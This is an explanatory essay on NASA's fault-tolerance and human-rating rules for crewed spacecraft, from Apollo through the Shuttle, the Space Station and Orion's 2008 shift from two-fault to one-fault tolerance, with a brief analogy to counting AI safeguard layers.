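# NASA's fault-tolerance rules for crewed spacecraft and what they imply for counting AI safeguards

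## What does it mean for a spacecraft to tolerate a fault?

Fault tolerance is the number of failures a system can suffer without a stated bad outcome. For a crewed spacecraft, the most important outcome to prevent is the death of the crew, and NASA's rules set how many failures a vehicle must tolerate without it. The required number was two in 2003 and again in 2005. Since 2008 the minimum has been one, and each program uses its own design and safety analysis to determine where a vehicle needs more.

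The two-fault rule came after Apollo, and NASA relaxed it before the Commercial Crew program, under which private companies now fly its astronauts, though people often get both points wrong. *Trends in Human Spaceflight* (Green, Havenhill and colleagues, 2019) describes the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo vehicles as relying on backups of a different design and on margins shown in tests; isolated uses of two-failure tolerance came later, with the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station. A NASA briefing, *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* (2011), traces the relaxation to Constellation, the earlier program to return astronauts to the Moon, whose engineers were designing the Orion capsule and the Ares I rocket. Commercial Crew inherited the relaxed rule from Constellation.

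The change reflects a choice between two ways to write a safety rule. The rule can set the number of failures a system must survive, or it can set an acceptable level of risk and require the designer to prove that the system stays within it. Writers of policy for advanced AI face the same choice, since a developer can promise a certain number of safeguard layers or promise a level of risk and argue that its system meets it. Safeguard layers are measures such as refusal training, input filters or monitoring, each meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. The value of either promise depends on whether the layers fail independently and whether anyone can measure how often each one fails.

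### Human-rating and catastrophic events

Human-rating is NASA's process for certifying that a space system can carry people safely. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) describes it as an evaluation of the total system, together with design features that let people work with the machine and features that let the crew get back from a hazardous situation. The process ends when the NASA Administrator, before the first crewed flight, formally authorizes the program manager to operate the system within set limits and for defined missions. A definition that A. Bond wrote in 1988, which NASA still reprints in its overview *Applying Human Rating to the NASA-STD-3001*, uses the older term "man-rating" and already includes safe recovery "from any credible emergency situation".

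The certification covers the vehicle that holds the crew and anything physically attached to it during the mission, so during ascent it includes the rocket carrying the astronauts. It does not cover a rocket that launches an uncrewed propulsion module for a crewed ship to pick up later in orbit, although some of the requirements apply to the module once it comes near the crew.

NASA defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables a crew member or passenger, or an unplanned loss of a major element of the crewed system that could lead to death or permanent disability. So if a rocket explodes and the capsule pulls its crew clear, NASA still treats the explosion as a catastrophic event that the design failed to prevent, even if everyone survives.

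Engineers also distinguish a failure, a part's inability to do its job, from a fault, the defect or bad state that causes it, such as a damaged circuit trace. The distinction matters in electronics and software, but it rarely matters when counting how many faults a system can tolerate. NASA's documents use "fault tolerance" and "failure tolerance" largely interchangeably.

### Counting failures

*Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, a paper by Anderson, Stott and colleagues, engineers on the Ares I project, gives the example of a valve that must open to let a fluid through. If the valve stuck shut, the vehicle would be lost. The paper assumes that the valve opens 95 times in 100.

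A system with one valve is zero-fault tolerant, because a single failure is enough for disaster. Adding a second valve on a parallel branch of the pipe makes the system one-fault tolerant, because the fluid still flows if one valve sticks. A third valve on a third branch makes it two-fault tolerant. If each valve sticks once in 20 attempts and the failures are independent, two valves will both stick about once in 400 attempts, and all three will stick once in 8,000.

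The tolerance is one less than the number of valves, because one valve still has to work. NASA's *Software Safety Guidebook*, an older document that still contains the two-failure rule for catastrophic hazards, applies the same count to controls, which are any measures that prevent or reduce a hazard. A system that tolerates two failures becomes unsafe only at the third, so each cause of a catastrophic hazard needs three independent controls.

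Computers have to be counted differently from valves. A valve that sticks shut stops doing its job, but a broken computer may keep issuing commands, and a person or another system has to notice that they are wrong. The Space Shuttle's designers had parallel units do the same work and compared the results. If two units disagree, the comparison can't show which is faulty. With three, the faulty unit can be identified because the other two agree, but once it is removed only two remain, and a majority can't settle the next disagreement. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, an account of the Shuttle's avionics (its flight electronics), gives this as the reason for four "strings", each a complete chain of equipment for a job. Two-fault tolerance therefore took four strings in the Shuttle, compared with three valves in the example above.

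The requirement behind the four strings was called "fail-operational, fail-safe". It meant that the mission could continue after a first failure, and that the crew could still return safely after a second, even if the mission was over. A vehicle built this way is two-fault tolerant for the crew's lives but only one-fault tolerant for the mission, so the number of faults a design tolerates means little unless we know which outcome it protects against.

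Fault tolerance also means little until someone defines what counts as one failure. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), a guide by NASA engineers, warns against definitions and assumptions that make the standard too easy to meet. Designers may not define a "component" as a single chip or card inside a box. Unless NASA agrees otherwise, they also may not assume that a failed part will behave in a convenient way, or that two failures will never happen at the same time. A temporary upset from radiation does not count as the one allowed failure, because radiation is a normal condition of spaceflight. A one-fault-tolerant computer system must therefore keep working through such an upset even after it has lost a piece of hardware. A vehicle built from fault-tolerant subsystems might still not be fault tolerant as a whole.

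### Functions that must work, and functions that must not happen by accident

So far the valve could do harm only by staying shut, but much spacecraft equipment can do harm in two ways. A parachute, for example, has to stay packed on the way up and open on the way down. NASA's *SWE-023*, a handbook page on safety-critical software, calls these two requirements "must not work" and "must work". Its example is a solar array that has to unfold in space. The software should start up with the unfolding mechanism switched off, and it should have to carry out commands in the correct order before it removes an inhibit, which is a block that prevents a hazardous action.

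Protection against accidents requires valves in series, one behind another on the same pipe, instead of side by side. Fluid then gets through only if all the valves open, rather than if any one does, so a second valve guards against one opening by mistake. The *Software Safety Guidebook* describes an electrical version with three switches in series in a firing circuit, so that an operator can make two errors without setting anything off.

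However, every extra valve in series is one more part that can block the flow when the crew needs it. Tolerating either one valve stuck open or one stuck shut takes four valves, on two parallel branches with two valves each. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, doubling the hardware from two parallel valves to these four raises the chance that the fluid fails to flow from once in 400 attempts to almost once in 100. That is still better than a single valve.

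The designers of what became the International Space Station ran into this problem. An early plan for putting out fires piped carbon dioxide from a central supply to every powered equipment rack. The gas had to arrive even if a valve failed, so each rack got two valves in parallel. But an accidental release could suffocate the crew, and the same rule applied to that hazard, so each rack needed four valves. The design became too costly and complicated, and the program settled on a portable extinguisher that an astronaut connects to a port in the front of the rack. Anderson and colleagues are not sure that this was the best answer, since it relies on a person being there.

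Designers of electronics face the same dilemma. Hodson and colleagues describe two computers that check each other and stop sending commands when they disagree. This makes a wrong command less likely but a missing command more likely, so whether it makes the crew safer depends on which of those failures would kill them.

### Backups, shared causes and parts without a spare

A backup can be a copy of the primary system (similar redundancy) or a different design that does the same job (dissimilar redundancy). For example, the Russian Soyuz capsule has a dissimilar backup for re-entry. If it loses its main attitude control, it can make an unsteered ballistic descent.

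Dissimilar designs matter because of common-cause failure, in which several redundant units fail from one shared cause. Anderson and colleagues give the example of flight computers that are all mounted without protection from shock and vibration. Strong vibration breaks a controller card in every computer, however many there are. The odds in the valve example assumed no such shared cause. According to *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of the shared cause.

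Using a different design for the backup reduces the risk of common-cause failure but doesn't eliminate it. NASA's human-rating standard warns of dissimilar backups that all draw power through a single conduit, where one cut disables them all. Wetherholt, Heimann and Anderson, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, also treat both similar and dissimilar redundancy as vulnerable to common-cause failure. Different designs also cost more and add their own failure modes.

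Some parts, such as the hull or the wall of a pressure tank, cannot have a backup. For these, NASA uses "design for minimum risk", which means engineers make the part stronger than it needs to be, build it to approved standards under special process controls, test it hard and inspect it. Such parts count as zero-fault tolerant, and every crewed spacecraft has some.

Probabilistic risk assessment gives engineers a common measure for comparing a strong tank with a duplicated valve. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate how often each step fails, and combine the estimates. One result is the loss-of-crew probability, the estimated chance that crew members will die on a given mission, usually written in a form such as 1 in 500. NASA distinguishes between a safety threshold, the highest risk it will tolerate for a mission, and a safety goal, a lower risk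 to aim for over many flights.

### A number of faults, or an acceptable risk

A rule that sets the number of faults a spacecraft must tolerate is useful because a reviewer can check a design against it without knowing any failure rates. The reviewer supposes that any one part has failed, or any two if the rule requires it, and asks whether the crew would survive.

The weakness of counting faults is that the count ignores how likely each failure is. If valves fail independently, three that each stick one time in five will all stick once in 125 attempts on average, while two that each stick one time in a hundred will both stick once in 10,000. A strict two-fault rule would still require the designer to choose the three less reliable valves, because a pair can tolerate only one fault.

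A similar case came up on Ares I. The rocket's upper stage had eight small solenoid valves, which worked the larger valves that feed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen to the engine. The larger valves had to stay shut while the first stage burned and then open for the upper stage. Anderson and colleagues report a study of a proposal to replace the eight small valves with a single three-way valve, to save weight and money. The single valve was less likely to fail than the set of eight, but it had no backup, while the set could lose any one valve without catastrophe. The single valve was therefore the better design by estimated risk but unacceptable by the number of failures it could tolerate.

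The case for writing the rule in terms of risk depends on whether engineers can trust the estimates. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* reports that, as of 2011, the agency still considered some prescriptive rules appropriate because nobody can validate a design argument that rests on reliability analysis alone. NASA's 1998 requirements had included a risk target, a better than 99 percent chance of safe crew return over the whole life of a program. Engineers found it hard to quantify the conditions a crew would face in an abort during ascent, and studies for the Orbital Space Plane, a later vehicle project, indicated that 99 percent was probably out of reach. The 2003 rules dropped the target but kept the requirement to tolerate two faults.

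Hodson and colleagues describe NASA's failure-tolerance and reliability requirements as complementary. Under the failure-tolerance requirement, a designer cannot omit a backup by claiming that a component is too reliable to fail. If the estimated risk is still too high once that requirement is met, the reliability requirement obliges the designer to reduce it further. A vehicle that must tolerate one fault may therefore need systems that tolerate two.

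## What did Apollo, the Space Shuttle and the Space Station require?

Apollo had a rule about failures long before NASA wrote one for the whole agency. *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity*, Kleinknecht's essay on how the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston designed the Apollo spacecraft, calls it the primary consideration in the design. The rule was that, "if it could be made so", no single failure should kill a crew member or stop the mission, and a second failure in the same area should not prevent the crew from aborting the mission and returning home.

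Apart from those last words, the criterion matches the Space Shuttle's fail-operational, fail-safe requirement. The last words made it a goal rather than a strict requirement, and Apollo's engineers pursued it as far as weight, cost and schedule allowed. They met it fully for some systems and partly for others, and the spacecraft's main engine had no backup.

### Apollo's backups

Some systems met the criterion by simple duplication. The command module, which carried the crew home, and the lunar module, which landed on the Moon, each had two independent sets of control thrusters, either of which could do the whole job. The explosive charges used for tasks such as releasing the parachutes each had two igniters on separate wires. NASA's *Gary Johnson* (2018), an Apollo electrical engineer's paper on the lessons of his career, reports that this arrangement saved the capsule on an uncrewed test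 flight in February 1966. A short circuit disabled one of the two firing circuits, but the other still set off the parachute charges.

Other backups could do less than the equipment they stood in for. The secondary water-glycol cooling loop could not cool everything the primary loop did, but Kleinknecht writes that it could cool enough to get the crew back to Earth. That would satisfy the survival part of the criterion, but it is harder to see how a crew with only the secondary loop could have carried on with a landing.

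The lunar module had a second guidance system with completely different hardware and software. It could return the module to orbit, from the descent or from the surface, about as well as the primary system. The different design protected the crew against a mistake common to both systems, particularly in the computer programs, though Kleinknecht says this was not the main reason for the difference. If both systems partly failed, the crew could fly more of the ascent by hand with whatever still worked.

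The Apollo service module's main engine had to push the spacecraft out of lunar orbit, and it had no backup engine. Engineers made it as simple as they could. Gas pressure fed the propellants to the engine through duplicated valves. The propellants ignited on contact, so the engine needed no ignition system, and its chamber had a lining that wore away slowly in the heat, so it needed no cooling system either. NASA would now call much of this approach "design for minimum risk".

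Three fuel cells supplied electrical power to two main circuits, or buses. Low, who managed the spacecraft program, says in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that one cell alone could bring the spacecraft back from the Moon. On Apollo 10, in May 1969, a short circuit disabled one cell in lunar orbit. An alarm soon sounded on another, which kept working after the crew reduced the load a little. Johnson concludes from this that critical systems should tolerate two faults, and that supplies such as electrical power need a further backup on missions beyond Earth orbit.

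A single event could still disable all three fuel cells. Lightning disconnected them all during the launch of Apollo 12, and an oxygen tank explosion on Apollo 13 led to the loss of all three. Batteries powered Apollo 12 until the crew could reconnect the cells. The lightning also knocked out the command module's computer, which was the backup for steering the rocket, but the primary computer was in the rocket and kept steering. Johnson advises making the backup different from the primary system or putting it in another part of the vehicle.

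NASA's rules for flight were stricter than its design criterion. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements* mentions a longstanding rule that a crew had to abort unless it had at least two means of returning safely. A crew could therefore have to give up the landing just because it had lost a backup. This nearly happened on Apollo 16. After the lunar module undocked, the command module pilot found a fault in the backup mechanism for swivelling the main engine. The primary mechanism worked, but the flight rules required both. Controllers delayed the landing for six hours, until engineers on the ground showed that the backup was still usable.

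### Reliability goals and testing

Johnson writes that Apollo also set a numerical reliability goal for each function. He gives a goal of 0.999985, or 15 failures in a million missions, for the service module after it separated from the command module near the end of a mission. According to Kleinknecht, engineers set such values and then compared designs to decide how much redundancy they needed to meet the mission's goals within the limits on time, cost and weight.

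Johnson says the amount of redundancy also depended on how critical a function was, how mature the technology was and how much flight experience engineers had with it. Apollo carried three fuel cells because they were new to spaceflight, but only two electrical buses because those were proven.

A goal of 0.999985 allows one failure in about 67,000 missions, so nobody could have checked it by flying. Apollo flew only 11 missions with crews. The goal was useful for dividing the allowable risk among functions, a more modest purpose than predicting accidents. NASA dropped its wider risk calculations for Apollo after they forecast more deaths than managers found believable.

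A reliability figure based on broken parts can miss dangers that arise when nothing breaks, as an incident on Apollo 11 showed. After the service module separated from the capsule, its two redundant controllers fired thrusters to push it clear. About five minutes later, the crew saw the module fly past them. Radar data showed that the modules on Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 had followed similar paths. Engineers found that under some conditions, such as propellant sloshing in the tanks, the firing sequence could lead to a catastrophic collision, so they changed the controllers to shut off one set of thrusters after 25 seconds. A collision could have happened with both controllers working, and the second gave no protection because it ran the same sequence as the first.

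Low attributes Apollo's reliability mostly to testing. Engineers shook components and exposed them to heat and cold before installing them, to find mistakes in workmanship. About 5 percent failed the vibration tests and 10.3 percent the thermal tests, although all of them had seemed ready to install. Duplication would have been a weak defence against defects that common. If one component in ten is defective, about one pair in a hundred consists of two defective components, even if the defects are independent, and a spacecraft has many pairs.

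### What changed with the Shuttle

The Shuttle's designers dropped the escape clause for the avionics, which had to be fail-operational, fail-safe throughout. One reason was that the Shuttle had to glide to a runway without engine power, which was as demanding as anything else in the flight. A backup that performed worse than the primary system could not have landed it. An Apollo capsule only had to enter the atmosphere at the right angle and open its parachutes, so a crude backup could get the crew down.

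Money was another reason, because NASA planned to fly the Shuttle often for paying users. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements* calls it completely unacceptable for a single failure to force an abort. Johnson adds that the digital avionics had no flight record, and that managers wanted to be able to launch even with one system down. He counts two levels of redundancy in Apollo's avionics and three in the Shuttle's.

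The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1974) lists principles for designing the Orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. One was to provide alternate or redundant means of performing critical functions, to make them fail-operational, fail-safe. The panel's definition of "fail safe" ruled out damage to the hardware as well as injury to the crew.

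Redundancy still varied between systems. The Orbiter had three hydraulic systems, three fuel cells and three main electrical buses. It had four sets of air-data sensors, three inertial measurement units (which track the vehicle's motion) and two radar altimeters. Its control thrusters were in four groups, any two of which could control the vehicle in all conditions, according to NASA's account of the avionics. The two engines for maneuvering in orbit met a lower standard. One could do the work of both, but the loss of either was cause for an abort, and their propellant system had single points of failure where a rupture could have prevented a safe return.

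Johnson thinks some of the extra redundancy was a mistake. Power engineers at NASA and the contractor recommended against a third main bus because the existing design was reliable and had already flown. The program added it anyway, which made the power system more expensive and more complicated.

### Four computers with one program, and a fifth

The Shuttle was aerodynamically unstable and could not fly even briefly without its computers. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements* notes that a wrong command to move a control surface to its limit could break up the vehicle within 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight. No pilot could react in that time, so protection against such commands had to be automatic.

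Four computers therefore flew the vehicle together. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, a 1976 IBM paper by Sklaroff, describes how they received the same data, did the same calculations and each sent a command to a different channel of the same actuator, the device that moves a control surface. The actuator added up the forces from its four channels, so three good commands overpowered a bad one. This gave the computers time to identify the faulty one. In each cycle, every computer added up its critical outputs and sent the total to the others for comparison.

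When only two computers were left and they disagreed, comparing them could not show which one had failed, so each computer also had to test itself. Sklaroff shows that these tests had to catch more than half of all failures for the second computer to be worth having. Two computers fail twice as often as one, so if half of the failures go undetected, the pair is as likely to cause a disaster as a single computer.

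This method required all four computers to run the same program in close synchrony. Sklaroff points out that even slightly different input data would make their commands diverge, and the comparison would then have found faults where there were none. But a mistake in the shared program is present in every copy, so when it causes all four computers to make the same error, their commands still match.

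Sklaroff describes a fifth computer of the same type that did non-critical work. By the Shuttle's first orbital flight in 1981, the fifth computer ran a separate backup flight program during launch and landing. Rockwell, the Orbiter's builder, wrote the backup independently of IBM's main program so that one programming error would be less likely to disable all five computers. The crew had to switch to the backup by hand, so it could help only if they recognized the problem in time. *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's onboard computing, ranks the resulting software among the most complex ever produced.

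### How NASA accepted single points of failure

NASA flew the Shuttle even though some of its parts had no backup. Engineers analyzed what would happen if each item on the vehicle failed. They rated an item Criticality 1, the most serious category, if its failure could cause the loss of a life or the vehicle, and Criticality 2 if it could cause the loss of the mission. The serious cases went on a critical items list, with a written justification for keeping each one in the design. The program had to grant a waiver before the Shuttle could fly with an item that did not meet the redundancy requirement.

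An item with a spare could still go on the list if ground crews could not check each redundant unit between flights, if nobody would readily notice in flight that one unit had failed, or if one credible event could disable all of them. These tests are sensible because a backup that nobody can check may have been broken for months.

The waiver process relied on managers to act on the risks that the analysis identified. Each joint in the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters had two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas, and NASA at first classed the joint as redundant. In December 1982 NASA correctly concluded that the joint had no dependable backup, because it could flex under pressure and leave the second ring unable to seal, and reclassified it as Criticality 1. The following March NASA waived the redundancy requirement and kept flying, with nobody obliged to fix the joint before the next launch.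 In January 1986 a booster joint leaked, and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

A later study by the National Academies proposed that engineers record every significant effect of each way an item could fail, instead of only the worst one, and state how they would control every cause. Besides redundancy, the controls could include design margins, supervision of manufacturing and limits on how crews operated the vehicle. A waiver would then have had to rest on specific measures that someone could inspect.

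### The Space Station

The International Space Station's rule depends on how bad the outcome would be. According to New Space Economy's *The International Space Station Safety Requirements*, a summary of the program's requirements document, SSP 51721, equipment must tolerate any two failures where a hazard is catastrophic and any one failure where it is "critical", the next level down. Operator errors count the same as equipment failures, so a two-fault-tolerant design must withstand two failures, two errors or one of each.

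Unlike the fail-operational, fail-safe rule, the Station's hazard rule covers only harm, so a design can satisfy it by shutting down, as long as the shutdown is safe. Shutting down is often dangerous, however. For example, undated course notes from Engineer on a Disk list the hazards of the Station's robotic arm, and the most serious class includes both releasing a payload without a command and being unable to release one.

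The requirements also allow design for minimum risk where failure tolerance would make equipment too complicated or expensive. A pressurized structure, for example, must leak detectably before it can burst. New Space Economy describes a review panel that applies the requirements to visiting spacecraft, experiments and crew equipment.

### Long stays and repair

Apollo's designers considered repairs in flight but rejected them for three reasons, according to Kleinknecht. Missions were short enough for redundant equipment to last without repair. Extra connectors and test points would have made the systems less reliable, and spare parts would have taken up scarce room. The crew relied instead on engineers on the ground, who could study a fault with full drawings and a simulator while the astronauts flew the spacecraft.

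These reasons are much weaker when people stay in orbit for months. Suppose that a unit fails on average once in 1,000 days and that the crew needs one of two such units to work. Both will fail on about one in 10,000 ten-day flights. Without repairs, both will fail on about one in 11 year-long stays, and with a third unit, all three will fail on about one in 35. But if the crew can replace a failed unit within ten days, two units will both be out of action only about once in 140 years. The calculation assumes independent failures, and it suggests that for long stays a spare part and a way to fit it can reduce the risk more than another installed backup.

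Restoring failed equipment mattered on short flights too. Sklaroff assumed that the Shuttle's computers would have two temporary failures for every permanent one. If the crew never restarted a computer after a temporary failure, the vehicle would lose the whole set 16 times as often as with continual restarts. Restarting computers only during quiet periods in orbit would reduce that to 1.6 times as often.

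Repair also changes the purpose of the second backup. When one of three units fails on the Station, the crew can wait aboard for a replacement while still protected against another failure. With only two units, they would have to either leave or risk disaster if the remaining unit failed before the replacement arrived.

A crew on Skylab, the American station of the 1970s, faced a similar decision. In July 1973 one of the four thruster groups on their Apollo spacecraft leaked during the approach, and another leaked a few days after docking. If the leaks had a shared cause, the other two groups might also fail and leave the crew without a safe way home, so NASA began to prepare a rescue ship. The mission continued after engineers concluded that the groups did not share a defect and worked out how the crew could return on the command module's thrusters if another group failed. They traced the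 later leak to a loose connector with a metal seal and a rubber seal behind it. The rubber seal counted as a backup, but in tests the propellant damaged it until it could leak.

### Comparing the programs

*Trends in Human Spaceflight* (Green, Havenhill and colleagues, 2019) compared the safety criteria for Apollo, the Shuttle and the later Orion capsule with records of problems on the ground and in flight. It describes Apollo as relying on dissimilar backups and tested margins. This fits the lunar module's second guidance system and Low's emphasis on testing, although Apollo also duplicated a good deal of equipment.

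Green and colleagues add that the "isolated" two-failure tolerance of the Shuttle and the Station made them more robust but also more complex. The word "isolated" fits the Shuttle as a whole better than its avionics, where the requirement was comprehensive. It fits the Station's written rule less well, since that rule applies to catastrophic hazards in general, although the exceptions for structures and pressure vessels exempt many parts.

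Green and colleagues found that some accidents and narrow escapes supported the existing requirements, while other trends in the records suggested that new ones were needed. They do not recommend a universal set of requirements on this evidence, and they warn that preventing past failures will not guarantee future success. Because the three programs had different vehicles, missions and technology, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in safety came from the number of backups. By the time of the study, Orion's general rule was to tolerate a single failure, with exceptions for parts that could not meet it.

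## Why did NASA give up a fixed two-fault rule in 2008?

NASA dropped the fixed rule after engineers found that the Orion capsule was too heavy for its rocket, the Ares I. Many of them had also come to think that a second backup in every system was a poor use of weight. But the dispute was older than Orion, and the strict form of the rule had lasted only a few years.

### Four versions of the rule

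*NASA's Human Rating Requirements* compares four successive texts. The first, JSC 28354, came from the Johnson Space Center in 1998. The other three are editions of NPR 8705.2, an agency-wide directive.

| Text | Equipment failures | Operator errors | Flight software |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSC 28354 (1998) | Critical systems must tolerate two faults. Where that is impractical, no single failure may cause the loss of the crew. | No separate rule listed | No separate rule listed |
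| NPR 8705.2 (2003) | No two failures may cause death or permanent disability. | No two errors, and no error combined with a failure, may cause death or permanent disability. | Redundant, independently developed software must control the vehicle in phases such as ascent and entry. |
| Revision A (2005) | The limit is the same as in 2003, but programs may justify exceptions. | The limit is the same as in 2003, but it covers only inadvertent actions. | The design must prevent common-cause failures in time-critical software or reduce their effects. Backup software is one option. |
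| Revision B (2008) | The system must tolerate at least one failure. An integrated design and safety analysis determines whether it needs more, and what type of redundancy. | The system must tolerate at least one inadvertent action. | The system must be able to limit software behavior that could cause a catastrophic event. |

The 1998 text let designers use one-fault tolerance where two-fault tolerance was impractical. The 2003 edition removed that allowance. In its announcement of the new document, carried by SpaceNews, NASA promised "maximum reasonable assurance" of minimum risk to the crew, but the sentence on failures made no exception where two-fault tolerance would be unreasonable. Revision A restored some flexibility by letting programs make an exception where failure tolerance was impractical, where more of it would no longer reduce risk, or where they relied on "design for minimum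 risk", as with a pressure tank.

So a program could have had some one-fault-tolerant systems under every version except the one from 2003. Under Revision A, designers started with two-fault tolerance and had to justify each exception, but since Revision B in 2008 they can start with one-fault tolerance. They must still support their choice with analysis, but they no longer need an exception to leave out a second backup. This matters most when a vehicle is overweight, because a team that needs to remove mass can cut a second backup more easily if only its own analysis requires it.

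The number of technical requirements also fell, from about 59 in 2003 to 51 in 2005 and 32 in 2008. Revision B states that no set of agency-wide technical requirements can guarantee a safe system for every mission. It asks project managers to work out the intent of each requirement and to build the safest practical system within their limits on mass, volume, cost and schedule.

### Commercial rockets and operator errors

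Fault tolerance was the most debated human-rating requirement, according to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*. Some engineers wanted to replace it with a reliability requirement, while others wanted full two-fault tolerance, as on the Shuttle and the Space Station.

The debate began to shift with the Orbital Space Plane, a crew vehicle that NASA planned to launch on a Delta IV or an Atlas V. Both were existing commercial rockets designed to launch satellites, so full compliance with a two-fault rule could have meant a substantial redesign. Mercury and Gemini offered a precedent for a lighter approach. Their rockets, unlike the Saturn V and the Shuttle, were not originally designed to carry crews. NASA had added some redundancy to them and run an awareness campaign for the people who worked on them.

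The commercial rockets also lacked the independent backup software that the 2003 edition required. The Orbital Space Plane program argued that it could reach the same reliability in other ways. One was a method from Boeing's 777 airliner, which runs the same source code on different types of processor, each with its own compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions). Another was to let the spacecraft's guidance system steer the rocket if the rocket's own system failed.

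Revision A accepted both methods, but they do not give the same protection. Using different compilers and processors guards against a fault in a compiler or processor, but not against a mistake in the original code. A separate guidance system with its own software could survive such a mistake.

Astronauts had a different complaint, about the 2003 rule on operator errors, which covered failing to act as well as acting wrongly. NASA's Crew Office thought the Station program's protections against such errors were sometimes "over-bearing" and did little for safety. It argued that inadvertent actions were the main problem, and that guarding against other errors made a system more complicated and created new opportunities for mistakes. NASA therefore limited the rule to inadvertent actions in Revision A. This relaxation, at least, is hard to explain as an attempt to save weight by putting the crew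 at more risk, since the crew's own representatives asked for it.

### Constellation's strict reading

Constellation's engineers interpreted the two-fault rule very strictly, even though Revision A allowed exceptions. Orion's systems became "stove-piped", meaning each had its own three or four strings of equipment regardless of what the other systems could do. The extra equipment made the weight problem worse.

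Miller, Leggett and Kramer-White (2008), in *Design Development Test and Evaluation (DDT&E) Considerations*, explain why such an approach can backfire. NASA's Astronaut Office requested the study early in Constellation to take a fresh look at how to build safe crewed vehicles. Miller and colleagues considered the two-fault rule a good philosophy if each failure was unlikely, two together were extremely unlikely, and no shared cause could defeat the backups. But they thought engineers should apply it first to what the vehicle has to do, such as steering, and then to particular equipment.

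For example, a spacecraft's small control thrusters can sometimes do the job of its main engine, so the vehicle may survive an engine failure without a second engine. Requiring two backups in every subsystem adds mass and complexity, which can make the whole vehicle less reliable.

Miller and colleagues also warned that a developer could call a system safe just because it tolerated the required number of failures. They recommended combining fault tolerance with a limit on the estimated probability of failure and with proven practices in design, manufacture and testing. They valued these estimates mainly for the investigation and debate needed to produce them, and much less for the numbers themselves.

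Constellation's engineers also objected to the strict rule because records of past launchers suggested that a first backup markedly improved reliability but a second added very little.

### Whether an abort counted as fault tolerance

The strict reading left open whether the crew's ability to escape from a failing rocket counted toward tolerating the two failures. For the Ares I, the answer determined whether the avionics needed three strings or four.

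As with the Shuttle's computers, the rocket needed four strings to keep flying after two failures. With three, the crew might have to abort after the second failure, so three strings could satisfy the two-fault rule only if an abort counted as part of the fault tolerance.

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements* gives conflicting accounts of whether Revision A let emergency systems such as abort count toward failure tolerance. Its comparison table quotes Revision A as requiring failure tolerance "without the use of emergency equipment and systems", the same words it quotes from Revision B. But a later slide says Revision A did not exclude the use of abort.

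Both accounts could be right if the dispute was over what counted as emergency equipment. The 2003 text named crew escape as an example of an emergency system. Revision A defined an abort as returning the crew in the spacecraft they would normally use for re-entry, so a designer could have argued that an abort used ordinary equipment. Alternatively, the table may repeat Revision B's wording by mistake.

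Revision B explicitly barred designers from counting an ascent abort toward fault tolerance, but it let them count an early return from orbit. The distinction makes sense because a crew returning early from orbit can use the normal re-entry equipment and usually has time to prepare, whereas an ascent abort has to pull the capsule away from a failing rocket.

The Ares I ended up with three strings, the same number as under the more generous reading of Revision A, but the justification had changed. The rocket now had to survive one failure without help from the abort system, which remained as separate protection. NASA had lowered the minimum number of failures to be tolerated and tightened the definition of what counted toward that minimum in the same revision.

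### Orion's weight problem

Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop Orion in September 2006. By June 2007, the design exceeded its weight limits, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit of the project, *More Stringent Entrance Criteria Needed for Project Life-Cycle Reviews* (2008). Orion's effective payload mass was 55,772 pounds, about 2.5 metric tons over its target of 50,250 pounds. Its gross weight at liftoff was 70,891 pounds, about 2 metric tons over its target of 66,504 pounds.

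Harris's October 2007 article *Saving spaceship Orion*, based on internal documents, attributes the mass limit mainly to the performance of the Ares I and the weight that the capsule's parachutes could land. The Space Station version of Orion was in reasonable shape, but the lunar version had only half its launch margin. In theory the Ares I could already launch a lunar Orion, but only with some of the capsule's fault tolerance removed.

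Skip Hatfield, Orion's project manager, thought engineers' habits were part of the problem. According to Defense Daily, he told reporters it was "almost a dogma" that a safe vehicle must have two redundant strings for every safety-critical system. Managers told the design teams to start from "one redundant system, one fault tolerance" instead and asked what their systems would then weigh. Meanwhile, analysts used probabilistic risk assessment and other methods to look for weaknesses across the whole vehicle.

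Hatfield said that removing one piece of equipment often allowed others to be smaller. With fewer electronic boxes, Orion needed less power and produced less heat, so its solar arrays, radiators and power distribution boxes could shrink. A second backup therefore added more than its own weight, because the equipment supporting it had to be larger.

### The Zero Base Vehicle

The project began the redesign by removing every component and function that was not vital to the lunar mission. Engineers recorded the removed items in a database and named the stripped-down design the Zero Base Vehicle. They ranked the items by their value for safety, robustness and the mission, then put back as many as the margins for mass and weight allowed. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes two rounds of these "buy backs", the first concentrating on safety and the second on everything else.

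The Zero Base Vehicle still had some backups. Bob Armstrong of the Constellation program, whom Harris quotes, said it kept single-fault tolerance for safety-critical items and zero-fault tolerance for mission-critical systems. This meant that one failure could end the mission but should not kill the crew.

Orion's guidance and navigation team had used a fixed standard that required the design to tolerate two faults for crew safety and one for mission success. The team now designed to tolerate one fault for crew safety, and added redundancy where that wasn't enough to stay within its share of the allowed risk of losing the crew or the mission.

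The life-support system went through a similar change. According to Scull's *Status of the Orion Environmental Control and Life Support Architecture* (2008), the vehicle's weight drove a major reassessment in 2007, which began with a challenge to move from a two-fault-tolerant to a one-fault-tolerant configuration.

Orion's designers eventually restored two-fault tolerance in key high-risk systems, including the avionics. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* does not list them all. In critical systems that stayed at one-fault tolerance, the designers used cross-strapping, which connects redundant strings so that working parts of one can be used with working parts of another. They wanted these systems to keep a reduced capability after a second failure.

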